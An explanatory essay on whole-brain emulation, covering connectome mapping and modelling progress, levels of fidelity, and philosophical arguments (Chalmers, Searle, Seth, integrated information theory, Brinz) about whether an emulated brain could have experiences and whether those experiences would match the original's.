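# The quality of experience in whole-brain emulations: fidelity, testing and responsibility

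## Whole-brain emulation, fidelity and the quality of an experience

Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to copy a particular brain into software. Engineers would scan the brain's structure in fine detail, build a computer model of its parts and their interactions, and run the model, which would behave essentially as the original did. Nobody has yet done this for any animal. Science fiction writers call the idea "uploading". Technical work still relies on the definitions in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford.

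The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one machine can run another machine's programs by reproducing its low-level operations. A simulation, in Sandberg and Bostrom's usage, matches a system's outward results. An emulation also matches the internal causes and effects that produce those results, at some chosen level of detail. They put the contrast in symbols as well. Let a system have a state x that changes from moment to moment by a rule f, given an input I, and let g turn the state into an output O:

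x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It is also an emulation if the states of the two systems can be matched one to one so that F is the same rule as the first system's f. The outputs of an emulation then agree with the original's because the inner steps agree, not because someone tuned G to match them.

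The strict version is unworkable for brains because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference grows until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. A copy that meets this standard may behave differently from the original, but only in ways the original might well have behaved.

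*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the writer's style and opinions. If a user asks about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent a plausible one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

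### From preserved tissue to a running model

Researchers first record the animal's neurons while it is alive, often by engineering them to glow when they are active, because a dead brain shows which cells connect but not how they fire. After the animal dies, they fix the tissue chemically, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice with an electron microscope. The images need extremely high resolution because the gap at a synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) is only 20 to 30 nanometres wide.

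Software then aligns the images into a volume and traces each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes splits one neuron into two or merges two into one, and people have to correct these mistakes. Mineault (2026) reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that this proofreading took 33 person-years for the first complete map of an adult fly brain. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses. It can be written as a large matrix of mostly zeros, in which the entry A<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, sometimes with a plus or minus sign to show whether the connection excites or inhibits.

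A matrix of synapse counts is not enough to run a simulation because, as Mineault points out, it omits the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. Modellers take some of these values from the literature, fit others to recordings and guess the rest. They usually simplify a neuron to a single point that adds up its inputs, loses a little of the total over time, and fires a spike when the total crosses a threshold. Shiu and colleagues' 2024 model of the fly brain simplified further by giving every neuron the same settings and using one global constant, found by trial and error, to convert synapse counts into strengths. At the other extreme, a detailed model of one neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable numbers, as Schons notes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, the October 2025 companion to the larger report. Recordings rarely determine so many values,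 and several incompatible sets may fit the same data.

The last step is to give the emulation a body. Modellers feed simulated sights, smells or touches into the sensory neurons, run the network, and use the activity of its motor neurons to move a virtual or robotic animal. The movement changes the sensory input the network receives next.

Assigning properties to cells is the weakest step. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who attended the Oxford workshop, complained in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the white paper behind the roadmap dealt almost entirely with scanning structure. It had little on system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. Later evidence is mixed. Schons cites a 2021 experiment by Holler and colleagues on mouse cortex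 in which the size of a synapse predicted its strength, so some function can be inferred from structure. But when Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons in a worm's head and measured how signals spread across 23,433 pairs of cells, the results often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also signal chemically outside their synapses. *How likely is brain preservation to work* reports a survey of neuroscientists in which the median respondent gave 41% odds that a well-preserved brain retains the information behind its long-term memories, with answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

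### How much detail, and what counts as success

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail for a brain model. Level 1 represents only high-level information processing, as in classic AI, and level 2 treats whole brain regions as connected modules. Level 3 averages over populations of neurons. Level 4 represents individual spiking neurons and changing synapses, and level 5 adds ion channels, currents and voltages. Level 6 adds the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters, and level 7 adds protein concentrations and gene expression. The remaining levels add the states of protein complexes (8), their locations inside the cell (9), single molecules (10) and quantum interactions (11).

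The roadmap's key assumption is scale separation, meaning that at some size between the atom and the whole brain, the larger-scale dynamics stop depending on the smaller-scale details. Lasers have this property, so a physicist can predict how a beam grows without following every atom, but turbulent fluids lack it. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if brains were like turbulent fluids in this respect. An informal poll at the workshop put the necessary detail at levels 4 to 6, though two participants hoped for less and two suspected that early emulations would need level 8 or 9. The workshop had left philosophy of mind off its agenda, so the poll doesn't show how much detail an experience needs.

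Success, too, comes in grades.

| Criterion | Name | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a, 1b | Parts list; complete scan | An inventory of components at one size scale; a full 3D image of a brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and inventory joined, so that each object in the brain has a counterpart in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or waking |
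| 4 | Species generic emulation | The species' full range of behaviour and learning |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain's than to any other's, with most memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role; at the limit, acquaintances cannot tell copy from original |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective states of the same kind that the particular brain would have produced |
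| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The copy is a continuation of the original person |

An emulation that met criterion 4 would reproduce a generic fly or a generic human, while one that met criterion 5 would reproduce a particular individual, recognisable to those who knew it. Only criterion 6b concerns feeling, and the roadmap does no more than name it. Sandberg and Bostrom call all three parts of level 6 "poorly-understood and hard to operationalize", and say it is not obvious how far meeting criteria 4 and 5 would also achieve them. Criterion 6b is also pass-or-fail. A copy that felt nothing and a copy in constant unexplained dread would both fail it, although only the second would suffer.

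### Where the field stands

Progress since 2008 has been large but uneven. Mapping is well ahead of recording, and both are ahead of modelling. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent larval zebrafish work. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 proofread neurons. On 3 September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the published map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord that links brain to body. With more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, it is the largest brain map by number of neurons.

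The table combines the 2025 figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons with the newer maps.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Share of neurons recorded at once | Notable model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten individuals | About 50% | 136 neurons and a body, crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80%, roughly once a second | A robot fish that holds its place in a current by sight |
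| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete, in both sexes | About 1% | More than 127,000 neurons, checked against feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex | 1–2% | 52,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 1 mm³ of cortex, barely proofread | Near zero | 86 billion simplified neurons, 120 times slower than life |

The human simulation is a very rough copy of somebody's brain. Its designers estimated the connections from an MRI scan, which averages over tens of thousands of neurons at each point, and used the simplest kind of neuron. The simulation is still informative as a test of hardware, since it needed about 14,000 graphics processors.

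Researchers have not yet managed to simulate even a nematode's brain. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes more than 25 years of attempts. Simeon and colleagues recently trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modelling the biology. The networks forecast a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending the forecast to around two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

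The models largely leave out neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that alter how neurons respond), hormones and glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells. They also mostly lack the growth and pruning of connections that goes with learning. Recordings and wiring from the same individual are rare, although Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary release of both for one zebrafish larva. Schons requires seven things of a "biologically faithful" emulation: a verified wiring diagram, diverse cell types, growth and pruning, neurons with internal compartments, interacting neuromodulators, millisecond timing and a virtual body. No model had all seven in October 2025.

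Estimates of how long the rest will take vary widely. Schons thinks a well-validated emulation of an insect-sized brain could arrive in three to eight years for $100 million or more. However, his budget includes no figures for the extra experiments needed on neuromodulators and on growth and pruning, both of which he marks "highly uncertain". His optimistic dates are the mid-2030s for a mouse and the late 2040s for a human. These assume generous funding and no major setbacks, and Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, hopes to draw money and talent into the field, so they are best read as what a determined programme might manage. His conservative dates are 10 to 20 years later for the mouse and 20 to 50 years later for the human. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect the mouse's wiring map alone to take another 10 to 15 years. The neuroscientists in the brain-preservation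 survey gave later median dates for full emulation: about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. Both Schons and the neuroscientists rank insects as the easiest to emulate, or nearly so, which means questions about an emulation's feelings will arise for small animals long before they do for people.

### Experience, valence and fidelity

An experience is what it is like to be in some state, such as tasting coffee or having a burnt hand. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. Valence is how good or bad the experience feels to whoever has it. The two can vary separately, as when a favourite smell becomes sickening during an illness. Valence matters most for an emulation's welfare, since a copy that saw red as slightly too orange would be much better off than one for which every touch hurt.

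"Fidelity" can mean that a copy matches its original in inner activity, in behaviour or in experience. Researchers test fidelity of activity by comparing the model's firing with recordings from the animal, ideally ones they did not use to build the model. They test fidelity of behaviour by comparing how the virtual animal and the real one behave. Every model in 2025 failed the "embodied" Turing test that Schons describes, which a model passes if observers cannot tell its movements from a recording of the living animal.

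A model can do well on one of these tests without doing well on the other. Immer and colleagues' 2025 model of the larval zebrafish predicts activity across nearly the whole brain, but it has no body and produces no behavior. NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body, walks, grooms and flies using engineered, biologically inspired controllers that do not emulate the fly's neurons, so watching it groom would tell us very little about what happens inside a fly.

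No such test exists for fidelity of experience. Electrodes can record a fly's spikes and a camera can film its legs, but no instrument can detect what the fly feels, or whether it feels anything. If the emulation of a person says that it is in pain, that report is also behaviour, and a language model trained on the person's diary could produce the same sentence. Any judgement about the emulation's experience must be inferred from its activity and behaviour, using some theory of how experience depends on them. Philosophers disagree about the theory, and some hold that a computer model would feel nothing however closely it matched the original.

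Suppose someone emulates a particular woman and the virtual body stubs its toe. The computation might produce a cry without any experience. The copy might have the same experience she would have had, apart from the ordinary variation between one stubbed toe and another. A fault in the copy, its body or its surroundings might distort the experience, so that the pain is, for example, ten times worse or never fades. Or part of the experience might be missing, so that the copy feels the pain but never the relief when it stops.

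Current models give some reason to take distortion and missing parts seriously. Drugs that act on dopamine or serotonin can change a person's mood without changing how they walk. If the valence of an experience depends on chemicals like dopamine and serotonin, a copy that left them out could pass a short test of movement and still have the wrong feelings. This is a conjecture, and nobody has shown that any existing model has feelings.

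Whole-brain emulation raises three questions. Could an emulated nervous system have experiences at all? If so, how closely, and in which respects, must it copy the original before anyone should trust that its experiences match those the original would have had? And who is responsible if those experiences are distorted?

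## Replacing a brain one neuron at a time: could a copy have experiences?

Nobody can yet build a whole-brain emulation of a person, so the case for thinking that one could have experiences rests largely on a thought experiment. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines silicon chips replacing a person's neurons one at a time, each doing exactly what the original neuron did. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the ache of a headache. Chalmers returned to the idea in *Mind Uploading* (2014), with software replacing the neurons.

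Chalmers wanted to resolve a deadlocked debate about functionalism, the view that the right functional organisation is enough for a mind, whatever the parts are made of. Opponents describe systems that have this organisation but seem absurd as minds. Ned Block imagined the population of China acting out the neurons of one brain, and John Searle imagined the same organisation in a set of water pipes. Most people feel sure that neither would have a headache. Chalmers replies that a mass of neurons seems no more likely to have one, yet it does, so intuition can't settle the other cases.

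### What the copy has to preserve

Chalmers argues that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences. He calls this the principle of organisational invariance. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, each part's possible states, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the inputs and on the earlier states of all the parts. It leaves out what the parts are made of. A copy with the same fine-grained functional organisation as the original brain comes close to meeting Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of an emulation.

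Chalmers counts a description of a system's organisation as fine-grained if it is detailed enough to determine everything the system is able and disposed to do. Dividing a brain only into its two hemispheres is too coarse, because many other things share that two-part organisation. He thinks the level of individual neurons is probably fine enough and that a coarser level might be. The copy must also be in the corresponding state at the time, since a sleeping twin may have the same wiring as his waking brother without sharing his experiences.

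Chalmers grants that an unfeeling silicon duplicate is logically possible, and argues only that the laws of nature rule it out. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that this is a modest claim, because the principle could be true even if only neurons, glia and similar cells can realise the organisation that experience requires. The principle would then hold for every possible copy of a brain, but no computer could be such a copy.

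### The fading argument

The first argument aims to show that a copy with the right organisation would feel something. It assumes the opposite and looks for trouble.

1. Assume that a silicon duplicate of a man's brain could share its organisation and yet feel nothing.
2. Build a series of brains between the man and the duplicate, each with a few more chips than the last. This needs chips that can do everything a neuron does to the cells around it, so that the organisation stays the same all along the series.
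3. The man has rich experiences and the duplicate has none, so experience must either vanish at a single replacement or fade over many.
4. Rule out the sudden loss. Chalmers relies here on continuity. In every fundamental law known to date, one quantity varies smoothly with another, and it would be bizarre if swapping one neuron, or a few molecules inside it, switched off a whole field of experience.
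5. Somewhere in the middle, then, is a person whose experiences have faded. Chalmers calls him Joe and puts him at a basketball game, where he sees tepid pink instead of bright red uniforms and has the mildest twinge instead of a throbbing headache.
6. Joe's organisation hasn't changed, so he still exclaims at the bright red and still believes that his head is throbbing. This needs the premise that people's judgements depend on how their brains function.
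7. A rational, attentive person cannot be so thoroughly wrong about his own experience. Joe is therefore impossible, and so is the unfeeling duplicate.

Chalmers says that this is an argument about plausibility, not a proof. He answers some objections easily. One is that the argument repeats the fallacy of removing grains from a heap of sand one at a time, insisting that no single grain matters, and concluding that the last grain is still a heap. But Chalmers allows the intermediate cases to differ by degrees, and objects to them because of what Joe would have to believe. Another objection is that some patients who have gone blind insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that illness has damaged the way these patients form beliefs, whereas Joe's reasoning is intact.

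Step 7 is harder to defend. The evidence for it comes from people whose brains consist entirely of living cells, and whether it still holds when half the cells are silicon is close to the point in dispute. A sceptic who distrusts the all-silicon duplicate when it claims to see red still has no independent reason to trust Joe. Block similarly objects that if experience does depend on the material, something would happen to it as the chips went in, so assuming otherwise begs the question. Seth (2025) endorses this objection in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. The argument shows that anyone who thinks experience requires living tissue has to accept that a sane person could be wrong about nearly everything he feels, but it doesn't show that nobody should accept this.

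### Why the judgements cannot change

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle describes another possible outcome, in a passage that Chalmers quotes at length. The patient knows that something is wrong. He is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." As chips replace his neurons, his experience shrinks to nothing while his body continues to behave normally.

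If this could happen, an emulation might be in agony while reporting that all was well, and no test of its behaviour would reveal the agony. In reply, Chalmers notes that the patient in Searle's story has new beliefs ("I can't see anything"), a new desire to cry out, and a feeling of amazement. Unless minds are entirely independent of brains, some process has to correspond to these new states. But the remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done without the replacement, when they supported ordinary beliefs about a red object, and the chips are doing just what the missing neurons would have done. Those are the only parts of the system, so Chalmers concludes that there is "simply no room" for the amazement.

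Chalmers's reply seems right, provided that beliefs depend on processing and the copy is exact, but it doesn't cover a faulty copy. If a modeller gets the connections between the circuits that register pain and those that produce speech wrong, the emulation's processing will differ from the original's in a way that could let it feel one thing and say another.

### The dancing argument

The fading qualia argument concerns whether a copy feels anything. It can't show that the copy feels the same things as the original, because a duplicate who saw blue wherever the original saw red would not be wrong about his experience in the way Joe is. The same is true of anyone partway along the series, who would see an intermediate colour and still tell shades apart. Chalmers's second argument deals with this case.

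1. Assume that a silicon duplicate could share a woman's organisation and see blue where she sees red.
2. Line up the brains that are 10% silicon, 20% silicon and so on. Nobody can get from red to blue in ten steps too small to notice, so two brains somewhere in the line must differ noticeably in experience while differing in no more than a tenth of their parts.
3. Take the first of these two brains, build a silicon version of the circuit in which they differ, and install it as a backup with a switch. This needs a circuit that can stand in for the living one without disturbing anything else.
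4. Flip the switch. The first brain now matches the second in every part that is doing any work, so her experience changes from red to blue. The premise is that the disconnected circuit makes no difference.
5. Flip it back and forth, and the colours "dance" in front of her. Her organisation stays the same throughout, so she notices nothing, says nothing and is not even distracted.
6. A rational person who is paying attention would notice so large a change in her own experience. The assumption must therefore be false.

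The circuit has to be fairly small. If the switch controlled half her brain, an opponent could say that flipping it created a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. Chalmers thinks 20% or 25% might still be safe. The same set-up also works against the possibility of an unfeeling duplicate, except that her experience would jump between vivid and faint. He considers this argument much stronger than the fading one, because the change happens at once and in full view of the person experiencing it. He also warns anyone who thinks that material matters for its own sake that the molecules in a living brain change constantly while its functions stay the same. If experience followed the molecules, everyone's might already be switching back and forth unnoticed.

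Seth replies with a line from the psychology of perception, "the change of experience does not always entail the experience of change," and cites work on change blindness, in which people fail to notice large changes to a scene. This weakens step 6 a little. But people typically miss such changes when their attention is elsewhere or something interrupts their view, whereas Chalmers's subject is watching for the change and can have the switch flipped as often as she likes.

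A more serious problem is that actually installing such a switch in someone's head would not test whether his experience changes, because the set-up guarantees the same report either way. Chalmers says that somebody could in principle do this, and that his report of a constant shade of red would be evidence hard to dispute seriously, but that report shouldn't change anyone's mind. The problem also matters for the Access, Monitor, Prevent proposal, which adapts the dancing argument to monitor emulations for suffering.

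Chalmers lists a few gaps in the argument but thinks none of them would appeal to an opponent. The argument doesn't exclude differences in experience that are too slight to notice, differences at the unattended edge of vision, or the idea that a person's distant past affects her present experience without leaving any trace in her brain. The gap that matters most for emulation is speed, since one cannot switch a circuit into a brain that runs much faster or slower. The human-scale simulation, for example, ran far slower than a living brain. Chalmers answers that one can imagine the experiment on a sped-up version of the slow system. That leaves only the possibility that speed by itself alters experience, which he finds arbitrary. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, likewise suggest that running a computation twice as fast gives the same experience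 in half the time.

### From a perfect copy to an approximate one

*Mind Uploading* describes a similar replacement using software instead of chips. Tiny devices attach themselves to neurons, learn how each one behaves and take over its work, passing the processing to a computer by radio until the computer is doing all of it. Chalmers considers the same possibilities as before, that experience disappears suddenly, fades or stays, and concludes that it stays. He also predicts that people will stop worrying about the question once their friends and relatives have had part of the treatment and are behaving normally. He may be right about opinion, but their behaviour is weak evidence about experience, since they would behave normally whether or not they still had experiences.

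The argument assumes that each element of the upload "duplicates its input/output behavior perfectly", and that the stand-ins for glia and for structures inside the neuron do too, if those turn out to matter. It also assumes that a computer can calculate everything a neuron does. Chalmers acknowledges both assumptions. Near the end, however, he says that a "good enough" simulation of a conscious system should be conscious too, and he doesn't specify in either argument how good that is. He is stricter in a footnote to the 1995 paper, where he says that if the silicon system fails to duplicate the organisation, the principle "does not even come into play".

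Every emulation that anyone could build will be approximate, and if the chips are slightly wrong, step 6 of the fading argument no longer holds. Joe's judgements may then change along with his experience, as they do when someone grows drowsy. He might report that the colours have gone dull, which would let somebody look for the fault. But an error might instead damage his ability to judge what he feels. Chalmers says of minds with impaired belief-formation that "anything goes", and a faulty emulation could have a mind like that. It might sincerely describe a headache it didn't have, or fail to recognise a real one.

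The argument may still support a weaker claim about approximate copies. If experience varies smoothly with the physical facts, as step 4 requires, then a small enough error should change experience only slightly, and one misplaced synapse would not destroy a mind. But smoothness doesn't determine how small the error must be, and Chalmers concedes that in some systems a slight change in one quantity produces a large change in another. A functionalist could make a stronger claim about a copy that meets Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, with errors smaller than the brain's own noise. If the copy does only what the original might well have done, the functionalist could naturally conclude that its experiences are also ones the original might well have had.

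No present model comes close to that standard. Most omit glia, for example, and Chalmers says that if glia play an important role, they are part of the organisation and need replacing too. A reader could therefore accept both arguments and still not know whether these models have experiences.

Matching behaviour is also a demanding test of whether a model is detailed enough. Suppose a model leaves out a slow chemical signal that brings relief after pain. By Chalmers's standard, the model is too coarse if the omission would change what the animal does in any situation, including those no experimenter has tried, so a few minutes of normal walking cannot show that the model is detailed enough. But the arguments may be too permissive about what happens inside each replaced part. *Mind Uploading* allows circuits to replace entire brain areas. If a circuit gives the right outputs, the rest of the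 brain will make the same judgements as before, whatever happens inside the circuit. If the chemistry inside a neuron doesn't matter for this reason, then the wiring inside a visual cortex would seem not to matter either, and an opponent could fairly object that this proves too much.

The argument is harder to apply to animals. Joe is implausible because he is a rational being with mistaken beliefs about his own experience. A fly presumably has no beliefs about its own experience, so its experience could fade while its behaviour continued without making it mistaken in this way. The functionalist can reply that if organisation fixes experience in people, it would be odd if it didn't do so in insects. That is a reasonable but additional step, and it matters because emulations of insects will probably come before emulations of people.

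### Simulated storms and integrated information

Searle's best-known objection is that conscious states are higher-level features of a brain's biology, and that a machine would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's to have them. In his view, running a program that describes those powers isn't enough. The usual comparison is with weather: "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer," as Seth puts it.

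Chalmers accepts Searle's example that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. Being wet requires water, while being a computer depends only on organisation. Neither example shows whether experience also depends only on organisation, but Chalmers has the replacement arguments to support the view that it does. He adds that nobody understands how neurons produce experience either, so our ignorance about silicon is no special reason to doubt it. Some might reply to Searle that the storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it but, as Seth observes, this assumes that simulated people feel things.

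Integrated information theory leads to a similar conclusion about ordinary computers, but for different reasons. According to the theory, developed by Giulio Tononi and colleagues, an experience is a structure of causes and effects in a physical system. Roughly, a system has a lot of integrated information if its parts constrain one another far more when the system is whole than they would if it were cut into pieces. These parts are physical, such as neurons or transistors, so software counts only through what the hardware does.

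Two connected neurons in a brain act directly on each other. When a conventional computer runs a perfect model of that brain, it stores their voltages as numbers in memory, and the processor fetches each number, calculates its new value and writes it back. Brinz (2026) notes in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* that the memory cells representing two connected neurons are in no closer causal contact than those representing two unconnected ones. The machine therefore lacks the dense web of mutual influence that the model represents. On this theory, the machine would have almost none of the brain's integrated information, and hence nothing like the brain's experience, however faithfully it reproduced the brain's behaviour.

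Whether an emulation has experiences could depend on its hardware. According to Seth's summary of the theory, a network in which signals flow only forwards has no consciousness, while one with the right kind of physical feedback has some, whatever it is made of. Being alive makes no difference in the theory, so a neuromorphic chip, whose physical components are wired together somewhat like neurons, could have experiences while running the same emulation that produced none on a standard processor.

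Integrated information theory does not obviously conflict with Chalmers's claim that experience would survive if neurons were replaced by chips wired together as the neurons were. But Chalmers extends his series further. He replaces the neurons with tiny people, then has fewer and fewer people do the work, using written notes of the state of each part, until a single worker runs the whole brain from the notes, much like a processor with a memory. Chalmers thinks experience would survive even this, while integrated information theory implies that it would disappear somewhere along the way, although the system would go on making the same judgements throughout.

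Bostrom and Shulman reject integrated information theory because it allows that sort of gap between function and experience. They argue that a good account of consciousness should help to explain why people have the concept and talk about it, whereas integrated information can be high or low regardless of what a system does psychologically. Their argument has force, but the theory's supporters can reply that it begs the question in favour of functionalism. If the theory is right, two runs of one emulation could differ completely in experience because the operator had moved it to another machine, even though recordings of the simulated neurons would look identical.

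### Could the brain's work be inseparable from its biology?

Seth's version of biological naturalism holds that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He begins by doubting that a chip, or anything else, could replace a neuron without changing what the brain does. In an example he takes from Rosa Cao, nitric oxide carries signals between neurons and passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. He also cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels suggesting that some spikes help protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals. If so, a neuron's firing depends partly on its metabolism, which a chip doesn't have.

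If perfect replacement is impossible, the brain's organisation changes as the chips go in, and there is no longer a reason to think that experience stays the same. Seth rejects the suggestion that we should just imagine a perfect chip, arguing that we learn little about our own world by imagining what its laws probably forbid. Chalmers had anticipated this objection. If silicon cannot do a neuron's job, no silicon duplicate exists and the principle does not apply to silicon.

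Both replies can be correct, in which case the principle would hold but be no use to anyone hoping to emulate a brain. It is less clear how far this worry extends to software. A program can calculate how nitric oxide spreads, so the example may only show that an emulation needs more detail and much more computing power. The underlying issue is what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation, and Seth thinks that scientists could partly test it. He describes measures of whether knowing the fine details of a system adds anything to predictions made from its large-scale behaviour. The details add nothing in a working computer, which is designed that way, but they might in a brain, because evolution has had no reason to keep the levels separate.

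Seth's positive case is more speculative. On his account, the brain constantly guesses at the causes of its sensory signals, and we perceive its best guess. Some of the signals come from inside the body, and the brain's guesses about those serve mainly to keep the body alive. He thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad. He then traces the process of staying alive down to single cells, which, unlike computers, continually rebuild themselves. He concludes that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, though it need not be made of carbon.

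Even a functionalist might accept that, if valence comes from regulating a body, an emulated brain with a crude virtual body, or none, could have badly distorted feelings despite every neuron being correct. The problem would be the fidelity of the body, which better modelling could fix.

The published and forthcoming replies to Seth differ in how much of his case they accept. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the defence of a biological view but thinks it is probably a mistake to tie it to an ambitious theory of prediction. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living things. If so, they cannot explain why only living things would be conscious. A third commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material and the surprising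 abilities of very simple systems, and considers it very unlikely that anyone can convincingly limit what consciousness could be made of. Outside the journal, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel complains in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that biological naturalists don't always make clear which property computers lack or why it matters.

Schwitzgebel's complaint seems the most damaging. Seth gives good reasons to doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does, but much weaker ones for thinking that a system that did do everything would still feel nothing. He says that his case is not watertight and may be "wrong altogether". He also allows that the seemingly special properties of living matter may turn out to be patterns of organisation at a finer grain, which would bring him much closer to Chalmers. His doubts don't lead him to dismiss precaution, because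 he takes the risk of creating new suffering seriously.

### Simulating a brain and duplicating one

Searle asked for a machine with the brain's causal powers but never said in detail what that would involve. Brinz tries to spell it out. He divides a scientific model into three parts: the mathematics, an account of which measurable properties the variables stand for, and an account of which physical processes drive the changes. A system simulates its target if its states follow the mathematics, and duplicates it if it also has the same relevant properties and works by the same relevant processes.

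His example is a simple model of a forest fire. The forest is a grid in which each square is empty, holds a tree or holds a burning tree, and fire spreads to neighbouring trees at each step.

| System | Follows the model's pattern | Contains things that burn | Fire spreads by heat | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A program on a laptop | Yes | No | No | Simulation |
| Candles on a chessboard, which students light and remove by the rules | Yes | Yes | No | Simulation |
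| Matches standing close enough to light each other | Yes | Yes | Yes | Duplicate |

Brinz uses "simulation" more broadly than Sandberg and Bostrom do in their roadmap. In Brinz's sense, a whole-brain emulation on a digital computer would count as a simulation, however detailed it was.

Brinz applies the definitions to Izhikevich and Edelman's 2008 model, which simulates part of the mammalian brain with a million neurons and half a billion synapses, to see what duplicating a brain would take. A duplicate would need vast numbers of components with the electrical properties of neurons and synapses. The neurons would have to produce spikes and work by moving ions. The synapses would have to respond to dopamine and enzymes, and change in strength over short and long periods. All the components would have to be connected in the right way. Brinz thinks existing devices appear to meet each of these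 conditions separately, except possibly the wiring. For example, one experimental device forms a working synapse with living dopamine cells.

Brinz argues that a standard computer doesn't duplicate even the brain's computations, which some functionalists will say are all that matters. It typically stores a connection strength as a pattern of charge across 32 capacitors. If the strength rises by half, the pattern changes, but no physical quantity in the machine rises by half. In a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, a physical quantity can rise by half along with the strength. Brinz rejects the reply that a simulation contains virtual neurons with virtual voltages, arguing that a virtual voltage is not a voltage and that the same calculation could equally well represent a fire spreading among trees or a disease spreading among patients.

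None of this shows that experience requires a duplicate, because a functionalist can accept all of Brinz's definitions and still deny that duplication affects how anything feels. Brinz does state more exactly what Searle's side requires, in terms that engineers could try to meet. Whether something counts as a duplicate also depends on the model. An artificial heart duplicates a real one as a pump, while a heart printed from human cells duplicates its anatomy but can't beat properly. A duplicate doesn't have to be perfect, as long as its measurements fall within the model's margin of error. Moving an emulation onto brain-like hardware might therefore satisfy Searle that it could feel something, but leave open whether the hardware was accurate enough for it to feel the right thing.

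### How experts divide

Bostrom and Shulman state that "Sufficiently high-fidelity human brain emulations would be conscious", though they present all their propositions as tentative. Surveys give some idea of how widely others agree, but their questions have tended to be about survival or memory, and people may answer those differently from questions about experience.

The PhilPapers survey of philosophers, which Chalmers runs with David Bourget, included a question about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds an exact copy out of new matter. Respondents were asked whether this is survival or death. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 40.1% said death, 35.2% said survival, 10.1% were undecided and 7.5% thought there was no fact of the matter. Someone who answered "death" could still believe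 that the copy would have experiences, since it is flesh and blood and hardly anyone would deny that it feels. Chalmers himself is fairly confident that a perfect upload would be conscious, but says he would hesitate before a procedure that destroyed his brain because he isn't sure that the upload would be him.

The survey of neuroscientists on brain preservation doesn't settle whether a copy could have experiences either, because its questions were about memories and when human emulation might be achieved. A neuroscientist could be certain that a preserved brain keeps its memories and expect a human emulation within decades, yet still agree with Searle that the emulation would feel nothing.

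McKenzie and colleagues came closer to the question when they surveyed people who work in biostasis, the long-term preservation of bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them. Of the 46 people they invited between April and June 2025, 22 responded. In one item, they asked respondents what they thought of whole-brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", and told them to imagine it "done optimally", on brain-like hardware if necessary.

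| Would it be revival, with continuity of experience? | Respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 |
| Lean towards yes | 3 |
| Unsure | 1 |
| Lean towards no | 1 |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 |

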